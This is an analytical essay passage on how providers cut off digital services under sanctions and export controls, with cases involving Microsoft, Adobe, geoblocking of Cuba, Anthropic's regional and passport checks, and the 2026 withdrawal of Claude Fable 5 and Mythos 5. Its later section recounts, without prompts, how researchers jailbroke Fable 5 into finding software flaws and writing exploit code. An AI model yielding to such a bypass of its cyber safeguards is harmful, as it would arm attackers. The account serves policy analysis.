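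The cost of checking helps to explain why a provider's size matters. A lawyer who advises companies about Cuba, quoted by Access Now, expected start-ups to follow the embargo rather than pay for legal advice. GitHub spent considerable time and money on a specific licence to serve Iran. A provider could let the customer pay for the review. A customer who stands to lose $5,000 would gladly pay $400, but a student in Khartoum might not have it.

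Lifting sanctions doesn't bring companies back if they consider the market too small. The United States withdrew most of its sanctions on Sudan in 2017, yet Access Now found that paid apps were still largely unavailable there in 2023. Sanctions may not fully explain this, since Apple may have other reasons for staying away. While the sanctions were in force, Sudanese universities relied on pirated software that could not update automatically and often contained malware. In Syria, the government opened its own store with replicas of foreign apps. A cut-off that sends people to a store run by the government it was meant to punish nearly fails the suitability step as well.

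### Nayara Energy

Nayara is an Indian company that owns about 8% of the country's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global. The Russian oil company Rosneft holds 49.13% of it. The EU sanctioned Nayara by name on 18 July 2025, so its status did not depend on whether Rosneft's stake reached 50%.

Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that it had lost access to its own data despite fully paid licences. Nayara went to court in Delhi, arguing that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored all the services on the morning of 30 July, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). The court closed the case but left Nayara free to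 return if the problem recurred.

Nobody has produced an EU order to cut Nayara off or an EU licence to reconnect it. Microsoft said only that it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU. Christakis thinks Microsoft probably took the cleanest way to avoid a violation by suspending Nayara worldwide and then looking for a lawful way to serve it. EU law directly binds Microsoft's Irish subsidiary and European staff, so the company had some reason to be cautious.

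If talking to officials was enough to restore the service, Microsoft could have done so before suspending it, or at least let Nayara read its files in the meantime. If Microsoft instead found a way to serve Nayara without its European staff, it could have prepared that arrangement for any customer at risk of being sanctioned. Microsoft may also have restored the service because it came to fear the Indian court more than the EU. It is hard to tell how much the suspension hurt Nayara, because shippers and insurers were reducing their dealings with the company at the same time.

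### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB) was a Dutch bank with 23,000 account holders. Russia's Alfa Bank owned 78% of it (Wessels, 2023, *2023-02-doc1 Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies*). In spring 2022 it collapsed within weeks, although it had more than enough assets to repay its depositors.

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Britain lists Alfa Bank and allows 30 days to end business with the group |
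| 6 April | The United States lists Alfa Bank and ATB, also with 30 days |
| 14 April | Microsoft cuts off ATB |
| 21 April | A sale of the bank falls through |
| 22 April | A court declares ATB bankrupt at its own request |
| 3 May | A judge orders Microsoft to give the bankruptcy trustees access |
| 6 May | Date on which other software suppliers had said they would end their licences |

On the day of the bankruptcy, the Dutch central bank (DNB) set out the causes in *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022). ATB wanted to wind itself down in an orderly way, but it depended largely on British and American systems. Suppliers and employees were leaving or giving notice, several large Dutch banks refused to carry out its payments, and it could not find replacement suppliers at short notice. Microsoft therefore did not bring the bank down alone, but its departure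 removed staff email during the weeks that the US government had set aside for an orderly exit.

GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt* reports that the bank's assets had already fallen from €1.4 billion to €953 million since the invasion of Ukraine, partly because worried customers withdrew their money. The evidence still supports calling the bank solvent. The Dutch deposit guarantee fund paid out €641 million within a month and had recovered all of it from ATB's assets by January 2024, according to DNB's *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (2024). The guarantee covered up to €100,000 per person, so most savers lost access to their money for a few days or weeks but did not lose the money itself. The bank's 93 employees in the Netherlands had no such guarantee. Sebastiaan Bennink, a sanctions lawyer whom GTR interviewed, doubted that the bankruptcy would hurt the Russian government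 much.

The trustees then needed the bank's records to sell its loans and investigate the failure. They set up a foundation outside the sanctioned group to take over the bank's activities, so that suppliers could deal with it safely. Amazon agreed to release 44 terabytes of data, Computable reported. Microsoft refused, calling the foundation a blatant attempt to get round the sanctions, and told the trustees to ask the authorities for an exemption, according to *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, an account of the case by the law firm VBK. The trustees' lawyer expected the exemption to take at least half a year.

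The judge gave Microsoft 48 hours to open the records and forbade it to delete any. Each further day of refusal would cost Microsoft €10 million, up to €100 million. The judge found no significant risk that Microsoft would face penalties for giving trustees access in a bankruptcy. Microsoft said it was looking for a way to obey both the court and the sanctions, according to BloombergQuint's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank*. VBK suggests that Microsoft may have deliberately waited for the order so that it had an excuse to show the sanctions authorities. If so, the formula above explains the delay, since a court order protects the provider at little burden to itself, while the wait harms the creditors.

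Wessels, by contrast, argues that the judge had less reason to override Microsoft's concerns for the account holders' sake, because the deposit guarantee already protected them. He also argues that the sanctions laws were unclear about bankruptcies. The point about the sanctions laws is fair, but returning a bankrupt company's own records to court-appointed trustees is very different from keeping a sanctioned bank in business.

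### Adobe in Venezuela

In October 2019, Adobe announced that it would shut off its design and document software throughout Venezuela to comply with a US executive order. After talks with the US government, it obtained a licence and restored the service within weeks, as Christakis describes.

The order blocked the property of the Venezuelan government but did not ban dealings with ordinary Venezuelans, such as a freelance illustrator in Caracas. Adobe might have had trouble telling the illustrator from a ministry that paid through an intermediary, and it could not have afforded the $400 review in the example for every subscriber. A single licence for the whole country removed the need to check each one. If Adobe had applied for it before announcing the shutdown, its customers might have noticed nothing.

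### The International Criminal Court

The US government sanctioned the ICC's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025 because of the court's investigations of the United States and Israel. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked his email. Microsoft's Brad Smith replied that the company had never ceased or suspended its services to the ICC. Christakis sets out both versions and treats the facts as contested.

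The two statements can both be true, because Khan could have lost his account while the rest of the court kept its service. If so, Microsoft took roughly the narrowest measure available. But a prosecutor's mailbox also contains material that concerns other people, including witnesses and victims, and someone at the court needed access to it.

Since then the United States has listed many more of the court's officials. When it listed four judges on 5 June 2025, it also issued a licence, OFAC's *General License No. 1* (2025), that gave companies until 8 July to wind down their dealings with them. In August 2026 the United States added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer (AFP, *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence*, 2026).

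The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost has been on the US sanctions list since August 2025. Amos (2026) reports in *There Are No Bricks Here* that banks in the Netherlands and Canada cancelled all her credit cards, although neither country had sanctioned her, and that she can't call an Uber or book a hotel. Prost, who once reviewed the cases of people on the UN's al-Qaeda sanctions list, told Amos that she had not really understood sanctions until she experienced them. Three judges are suing to overturn their listings and the order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

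On 24 September 2026, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had stopped working with the International Criminal Court. The report is unconfirmed. If it is true, Microsoft went further than the US sanctions required, because at that point they covered named officials but not the court itself.

Two weeks later the United States listed the court itself. Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* that the listing cut the court off from American technology companies and gave businesses six months to end their dealings with it. But on the same day OFAC issued four general licences, including one for "telecommunications and enterprise software", as a second post on Mr. Sanctions shows. According to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), by the Russian state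 agency Sputnik, which cites a Dutch newspaper, that licence lets American firms keep supplying, developing and maintaining such software for the court and has no end date. A provider that acted on news of the listing alone would have given notice to a customer it was still allowed to serve.

The EU could extend its blocking statute, which Bank Melli relied on, to these sanctions. European providers may then be forbidden to comply with them. The Dutch foreign minister has called the statute the "nuclear option", and Quell reports that there have been talks about using it quickly if necessary.

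### Exemptions, and who might exploit them

In 2021 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights called for a critical re-evaluation of unilateral sanctions and warned that sanctions can't protect human rights if they violate them. UN experts have since described overcompliance with the sanctions on Iran as a serious threat to human rights. Access Now, which cites these statements, supports sanctions on spyware companies and on Myanmar's military rulers. It wants every sanctions programme to exempt open and secure internet access from the start, so that people don't have to campaign for an exemption after losing service. It also asks authorities to consult the people affected and review their measures regularly.

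Its proposals for companies are more practical. Companies should apply for licences and describe the process publicly, publish figures on the customers they cut off, and tell those customers which rule applied and how to appeal. It cites RIPE NCC, the Netherlands-based association that hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, which freezes the addresses of sanctioned members and reports on this every quarter.

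One objection to broad exemptions is that sanctioned companies would use them to evade sanctions. If a law exempted all "essential digital services", a sanctioned arms dealer could describe his accounting system as essential. Microsoft had a version of this worry about the ATB foundation, and in another case the worry might have been justified. Access Now itself warns that goods reach Myanmar through neighbouring countries.

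A precise exemption is harder to abuse than a vague one, and honest providers can use it sooner because their lawyers need less time to decide whether it applies. The ICC licence names the customer and the kind of service, so an impostor would find it hard to exploit. A licence for ordinary email and file storage in a whole country is broader, but those services would be of little help in building a missile.

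Christakis adds that sanctions have rarely led to the suspension of core digital services and warns against building policy around exceptions. He would prefer democracies to agree on what sanctions mean for these services, with quick contact between authorities and protection for essential services. He is probably right that such suspensions are rare for large organisations, since newspapers report them. But nobody counts the $240 customers whom providers turn away at sign-up, and the calculation suggests that these cases are more common.

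### What to do when a customer is listed

Suppose a cloud company learns that the majority owner of one of its customers is now on a sanctions list. The customer runs appointment software for 40 clinics. The cloud company can avoid most unnecessary harm by taking five steps in order.

1. Identify the exact prohibition. The company should write down which law applies, which of its own subsidiaries that law binds, and whether it covers this customer and this service. An American listing may block the software firm through its owner, but the clinics are not blocked merely because they use its software.
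2. Look for a licence. The company should read the current licences themselves, including any period for winding down. ATB's suppliers had 30 days, and Microsoft used eight.
3. Ask the authority. In the United States this is OFAC, and in the EU it is usually an agency of the member state. An answer may take days or half a year, so the company should ask at once and request temporary permission for anything that patients need. While a wind-down period lasts, it can keep the service running.
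4. Separate the listed part. If one official is on the list, the company can close one mailbox. If an owner is, the customer may be able to sell the shares or hand the business to an independent administrator, though the company should ask the authority whether that is enough. The clinics could also take over the hosting contract themselves, provided that no money goes to the owner.
5. Wind down with access to data. If the service has to end, the company should announce the date, help the clinics export their appointments and delete nothing. Where even an export needs permission, it should preserve the data and apply for that permission on the first day, before anyone has to sue for it.

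## Blocking by country, nationality or ownership

A sanctions list names the people and companies it covers, but a restriction on a whole country leaves the provider to decide what ties a customer to that country. The provider can base this on where the user connects from, where they live, which passport they hold, or who owns their company.

### Location, residence, citizenship and ownership

Suppose a Russian engineer lives in Auckland, works for a Dutch firm with a Chinese majority owner, and is spending two weeks with her parents in Kazan. If a provider blocks Russia and China by location, she loses access for those two weeks. If it blocks by residence, she keeps access throughout. If it blocks by citizenship, she never has access. If it blocks by ownership, she loses her work account but keeps her private one.

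| Criterion | Usual check | How it errs | Whom it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | IP address | VPNs and relay servers hide it | Travellers, and people whose VPN happens to exit in a blocked country |
| Residence | Billing address or payment card | Someone else may pay, or one account may cover several countries | Recent migrants who still use a bank card from home |
| Citizenship | Passport or national identity card | The document is reliable, but is weak evidence of where its holder lives | Emigrants, refugees and exiles |
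| Ownership | Company registers and the customer's own answers | Holding companies hide owners, and owners change | Staff of firms whose foreign owner has no say in their work |

*State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model reseller OpenRouter, sorted users by billing country because location data from IP addresses was usually imprecise or anonymised. The study acknowledges that this would misplace people who use a shared company account or let someone else pay. Anthropic tells customers to make sure their billing address matches the country of their payment method, which could cause problems for a recent migrant.

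Contracts often combine several criteria. When OpenSea, a marketplace for digital art, removed artists in Cuba, Blockworks reported that the company excludes anyone "located in, ordinarily resident in, or organized under the laws of" an embargoed country. Under that wording, a Cuban painter who had settled in Madrid could still sell on OpenSea. Rules based explicitly on citizenship seem to be rarer, although the US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's new models applied to foreign nationals.

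### What researchers have measured

Researchers know much more about how websites block countries than about how AI companies do. In *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024) tested access from Cuba to 10,093 web domains in May 2023. Nearly all came from a ranking of the 10,000 most popular domains, and Cuban users suggested the rest.

The team first removed every domain that it could not reach from two servers in the United States and one in Britain, which left 6,396. It then tried to open each one from a collaborator's home computer in Cuba. A failure could mean a poor connection, Cuban censorship or a refusal by the website, so the team retried many failed connections more slowly and traced how far others got. It attributed failures inside Cuba's network to censorship, which explained 14 domains. When a connection failed close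 to the website's own servers, the website was probably refusing Cubans. When a page did load, the team compared its length with the normal version and examined pages that differed by more than 30%.

Ablove and colleagues found 546 domains that blocked Cuba, about one in twelve of those that worked elsewhere. Of these, 151 returned no page at all, so a visitor in Cuba saw much the same error as on a bad connection. The other 395 returned a page, but only 79 of those pages gave the visitor's region or US sanctions as the reason. The researchers conclude that 88% of the blocking domains gave no informative notice, although these counts put the figure nearer 86%. The dating site match.com mentions the embargo in its terms of service, but people in Cuba can't open them.

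These sites could explain the block with almost no effort. Amazon's content delivery network has two refusal pages that differ in a single phrase. Visitors see either a statement that the site blocks their country or only "Request blocked".

Ablove and colleagues also surveyed ten Cubans, whom they reached through personal contacts and nonprofit groups. All ten had seen pages refusing them access, and nine used tools to get around the blocks. One said these tools were illegal in Cuba, and another said they made the connection slower and more expensive. Seven knew of no local alternative to the blocked services. Some blamed foreign websites for blocks that were more likely Cuban censorship. Half were software developers or network administrators, so other Cubans are probably less able to get around a block.

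The count of 546 also has weaknesses. The team used one computer on one unstable connection and automatically counted most "403 Forbidden" errors as country blocks. Some of those sites may have refused the connection for another reason, such as suspected automated traffic. The study can't show that sanctions caused each block, since websites also block countries because of copyright licences and privacy law.

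Still, some of the blocks are hard to justify. Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi (2024) point out in *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* that Cubans can't open bioRxiv, a free archive of life sciences papers. They read the US licences as allowing any free website to serve Cuba. Ablove and colleagues found no case of American authorities punishing a company for offering a free online service there. Of the domains that blocked Cuba in categories US policy favours, such as education and communication, 44% had a free version, which Cubans also couldn't use. As with other sanctions, refusing everyone costs a company less than checking each case.

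*403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) was the first large global study. It tested more than 14,000 sites through home connections in 177 countries, according to the University of Michigan School of Information, and found blocking in nearly all of those countries. Iran, Syria, Sudan, Cuba and Russia had the most. The study counted only 66 sites that blocked Cuba among the 10,000 most popular, but it looked only for refusal pages from content delivery networks, so the later count of 546 can't be read as growth.

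Blocking can increase quickly in a crisis. In May 2022, three months after the invasion of Ukraine, 286 of the 10,000 most popular domains refused connections from Russia, according to a summary of a later study by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. Country blocks also affect phone calls. *Democratizing Measurement of Critical Mobile Infrastructure* (2026) tested the servers that let phones make calls over Wi-Fi and found country blocks at many European and Asian operators. One Slovak operator refused all connections from outside the European Economic Area, which can stop its own customers from calling home while abroad.

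No comparable count seems to exist for AI services. The nearest evidence is *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which describes a large market of unofficial resellers, or "shadow APIs", that excluded users turn to. Their customers include researchers, since major AI conferences receive many papers from China and other places where the leading models are unavailable. High prices also drive some of the demand. As the title suggests, a reseller may supply a different model from the one it advertises. A researcher who unknowingly tests the wrong model may publish wrong results, and readers in every country may rely on them.

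### The model providers' regional rules

Anthropic's published list of countries where it offers Claude omits Russia and China. In September 2025 the company added a rule excluding any organisation subject to control from an unsupported country, wherever the organisation operates (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported countries. The Decoder called the ownership rule the first of its kind from a major American AI company.

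Anthropic gave two main reasons. Authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their leaders would rather refuse. A subsidiary abroad could also use Claude to build military applications or to improve a rival model through distillation. Anthropic added that Chinese companies had kept getting access through subsidiaries in other countries, so restricting access by location alone had not worked.

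The rule appears to add shareholdings together, as OFAC's does. Suppose a Shenzhen manufacturer owns 30% of a Singapore company, a Beijing investment firm owns 25% and the Singaporean founder owns the rest. The rule would exclude the company. If the Beijing firm sold a 6% stake to the founder, the Chinese share would fall to 49% and the company might qualify again. But Anthropic could still exclude it if the Shenzhen manufacturer controlled it in another way, such as through a right to appoint the directors.

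According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), a company registered in an unsupported country may not use Claude, and neither may its staff, even if they work in a supported country. Read literally, the rule would cover the private account of a translator in Warsaw who works remotely for a Moscow publisher. Russian news channels reported the rule as a new ban in November 2026, but Meduza found no changes between Anthropic's May and November country lists.

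Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the Singapore subsidiaries of large Chinese technology companies. Anthropic's rule may protect Claude from copying, but it does much less to keep Chinese-controlled companies from using American AI.

### The Russian passport complaints

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026, at first for only "a few use cases", according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). From 1 October, users in Russia, including a manager at the Russian technology company Yandex, reported a wave of bans, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Anthropic's rules clearly exclude people in Russia.

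Different complaints followed later that month. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, a supported country. He used Claude for work, and Anthropic suspended his account without explanation as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport for an identity check. It had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. Russians in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. Another user could still export old conversations but lost an appeal.

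The user in Georgia published what appears to be Anthropic's letter to him. It cited "a large number of signals" that his account had broken the usage policy and said staff had reviewed them, but it did not identify the violation. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that nobody has independently confirmed that the letter is genuine or that nationality alone caused any of the bans.

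Anthropic had not commented when Meduza and Tech Times UK published their reports at the end of October. Its regional policy lists places and does not mention citizenship. Its help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists repeated policy violations as a reason a user may be banned after a check. Another version of the page also lists being under 18 and creating an account from an unsupported location, but neither version lists nationality.

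These facts have at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may treat a Russian passport as evidence that its holder lives in Russia, which would fit Meduza's report that the bans affected people abroad who had no residence permit in another country. Alternatively, Anthropic may ask for documents mainly when an account already looks suspicious, for example because of a VPN, and the passport then adds to the suspicion. People who pass a check have little reason to post about it, so the complaints can't be used to estimate how often Russians fail.

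EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that some Chinese passport holders kept their accounts after a check, while one passed on 31 October but lost access after a second review on 12 November. The accounts that stayed open are evidence against an automatic ban on Chinese citizens, but Anthropic might treat Russians differently. Comparing ban rates for Russian and other passport holders with similar connection and payment records would largely settle whether it does, but Anthropic had released no totals for checks or closures by 12 November.

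A passport is poor evidence of residence, even when the account looks suspicious. Suppose 100 people who appear to be in New Zealand show Russian passports, and 30 of them are in Russia using a VPN. Banning all 100 would wrongly cut off 70 people. Asking for a New Zealand driving licence or tenancy agreement would clear many of the 70, and few of the 30 could produce one.

### What identity checks add and what they cost

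Used well, identity checks let a provider restrict access more narrowly than a country block does. A resident of a supported country can show that their IP address gives the wrong location. A provider could also vet and admit a hospital researcher in an excluded country while still refusing everyone else there.

Checks also make it harder for one organisation to pose as thousands of customers. If each of the about 25,000 fake accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had needed a different verified person, the operators would have had to recruit or impersonate that many people. Some resellers might still pay strangers to pass the check for them.

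The first harm is to privacy. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds users' documents and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic can view the records, for example during an appeal, but promises not to copy the images or train models on them. These limits help, but a leak would do lasting damage because people can't change their faces the way they can change a password. Someone who asks an AI model about an illness or an abusive partner may also stop using it rather than hand over a passport.

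Some people don't have the identity documents a provider requires. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards, but not photocopies, digital IDs or temporary paper documents, and the newer version of its help page also rules out expired documents. An asylum seeker may have only a temporary paper document, and a political exile may have an expired passport and good reason not to visit the embassy that could renew it.

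A passport check also reveals the customer's citizenship, which the provider may not need to enforce a regional limit based on where customers live. Staff or software can then act on that information. The provider could instead ask the verification company only whether the person lives in a supported country. Letting customers choose which document to show would also help. EconoTimes reports complaints from users who could not change the type of document when Claude asked for a second one.

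The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for customer checks by cloud companies, reproduced in AGORA, would have covered foreign customers but counted anyone physically in the United States as a "U.S. person", regardless of nationality. It would have exempted a Russian student in Chicago but not a German firm in Berlin. Cloud companies would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, places of use, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it.

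The proposal treated people who failed a check more carefully than an instant ban would. It required each cloud company to set out when it would refuse an account, when it would allow restricted or closely monitored use while checks continued, and when it would close the account. Companies also needed a procedure for redress. However, they would have had to keep identity records for at least two years after an account closed, which would increase the harm from a leak.

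The proposal was still not law in March 2025, and the narrower chip rule of November 2026 does not require every cloud company to verify every foreign user.

### Country as a stand-in for risk

A user's country can be an easily checked clue to abuse. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues, 2018) found that websites may block regions because they fear fraud or because distant regions are expensive to serve. A small online shop with no customers in a country may lose nothing by blocking it, and may be unable to afford a better way to detect stolen cards.

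Blocking a country cuts off mostly ordinary users, even if its rate of abuse is high. Suppose an AI company has 10 million users, including 200,000 in a country where 2% of users are abusive, ten times the rate elsewhere. Blocking that country would cut off 4,000 abusers and 196,000 ordinary users, while 19,600 abusers in other countries would keep their access.

Abusers are also more likely than ordinary users to evade the block. If 70% of abusers switch to relay servers but only 20% of ordinary users do, the block stops 1,200 abusers and 156,800 ordinary users, or about 131 ordinary users for each abuser.

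The company could instead ban users based on their conduct. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the abusers in that country and 1% of its ordinary users, and the company bans everyone flagged. If 70% of the banned abusers again find a way back, the bans stop 1,080 abusers and wrongly shut out 1,960 ordinary users. The country block stops only 120 more abusers and shuts out 154,840 more ordinary users. It fails the necessity step of the proportionality test unless those 120 abusers are exceptionally dangerous.

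The comparison depends on how many abusers the detector catches. If abusers behave so much like other customers that the detector catches only 10% of them, it stops 120, and the country block stops 1,080 more. The block would then be worthwhile if the average abuser did more than about 143 times the harm an ordinary user would suffer from losing the service. That much harm is plausible from a laboratory copying a model, but not from someone sharing a subscription with a flatmate.

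Providers can also block far too large a region. Afroz and colleagues cite research on an online forum where Western web administrators saw Africa as a source of abuse with no legitimate users, and often advised each other to block the whole continent over abuse from one part of it. Afroz and colleagues compare such blocks to indirect discrimination, in which a rule that doesn't mention a group still harms it far more than others. Under American law, such unequal harm calls for a justification but is not automatically illegal. A provider can offer one if it has measured its fraud losses, but not if it copied its blocklist from a forum.

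Anthropic's argument about compulsion is stronger than the argument from abuse rates because it doesn't treat country as a sign of individual misconduct. If a government can order any company under its control to hand over what it has, even an honest company poses the risk. But the argument mainly concerns organisations with data or technical skills that a government wants. It applies less to a student in Kazan, and less still to a Russian who has moved to Auckland, although a government can pressure relatives at home. It therefore supports an ownership rule better than a country block, and gives very little support to refusing emigrants because of their passports.

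## Withdrawing a model from every user

An order that bars people by nationality is hard to obey when a provider doesn't know its users' nationalities. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic such an order for its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both off for everyone. This was the government's first use of export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS.

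Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks and other dangerous uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

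### From a test at Amazon to a worldwide shutdown

By 11 June, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model.

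At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to review the findings, and that the agency thought it was possible to remove Fable 5's safeguards.

The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday's events. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing anything, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export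 Controls on Anthropic* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Amodei had refused to either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused a fix (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

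Even checking passports would not have shown which users could keep access, because US export law treats lawful permanent residents like citizens. A French engineer in Boston could have kept using Fable 5 with a green card but not with a temporary visa.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without any bypass. Anthropic ran further tests over the next two weeks, in which GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code.

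Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask. Anthropic stood to benefit from her conclusion. But anyone with the report can check it by giving the same prompts to other models, which makes it better evidence than an assurance from either side.

Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. If so, the older models' performance on Amazon's examples was irrelevant, because Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. An official also told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the level that made Mythos a threat. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress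 that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. That evaluation does not appear to be public.

The government was also worried about China. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Access to the earlier version of Mythos had already caused friction. The administration had approved 111 trusted organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

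### What customers lost

Cloud companies and resellers then cut off their own customers' access. Amazon Web Services (AWS) revoked both models "for all users in all regions", according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* said the company did not know if or when Fable 5 would return.

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", but nobody seems to have counted how many used it or measured how much the 18 days without it harmed them. The damage was limited because every other Claude model stayed available, including Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model until that week, and because Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. The same shutdown a year later would have done far more harm. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*,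 customers could normally expect no retirement before June 2027 and at least six months in which the old model still works.

Switching to an older model also took effort. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that their sales tools or coding software might call Fable 5 without anyone having chosen it, especially if the software adopts the newest model automatically. The law firm advised companies to check their promises to customers, their data-handling rules and any testing a replacement model needs before rerouting that work. This might take days at a bank, compared with minutes for a hobbyist.

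*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. That is possible for a young firm that had just built a product on the new model, but the company would have to explain why Opus 4.8 couldn't do the work, since some model presumably did it until 9 June.

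Partners had no equal substitute for Mythos 5, which they had used to find flaws before attackers did. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss hurt some allies' cyber capabilities. Some of the harm may come later, as foreign customers protect themselves against another shutdown. Lawfare recounts that a Japanese laboratory soon advertised a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

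### The repair

Access came back in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations at first.

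In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Days after the relaunch, users complained of tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The fix looks like a poor trade on Anthropic's own evidence. Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could find the same flaws. The fix therefore protects almost nobody against this technique, while it hinders honest programmers every day. It makes more sense if the technique could have led to something worse, or if the fix was needed to get the model back.

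As further concessions, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own research.

### The government's order

The proportionality test has no legal force in this dispute, but it separates questions that the public argument ran together.

The legal basis for the order was weak. Lutnick could cite a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority at least plausible, since answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick also relied on a rule about military-intelligence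 users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. Users of a hosted model also receive only its answers, and the bureau's export rules still excluded cloud computing at the time, so a company reading those rules in May could hardly have foreseen the order.

Stopping foreign attackers from getting a cyberweapon is a legitimate aim. Critics suspected revenge, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. The government lifted the controls once it had a fix, which fits a security motive better than a wish to punish. Even if the motives were mixed, the aim would still be legitimate.

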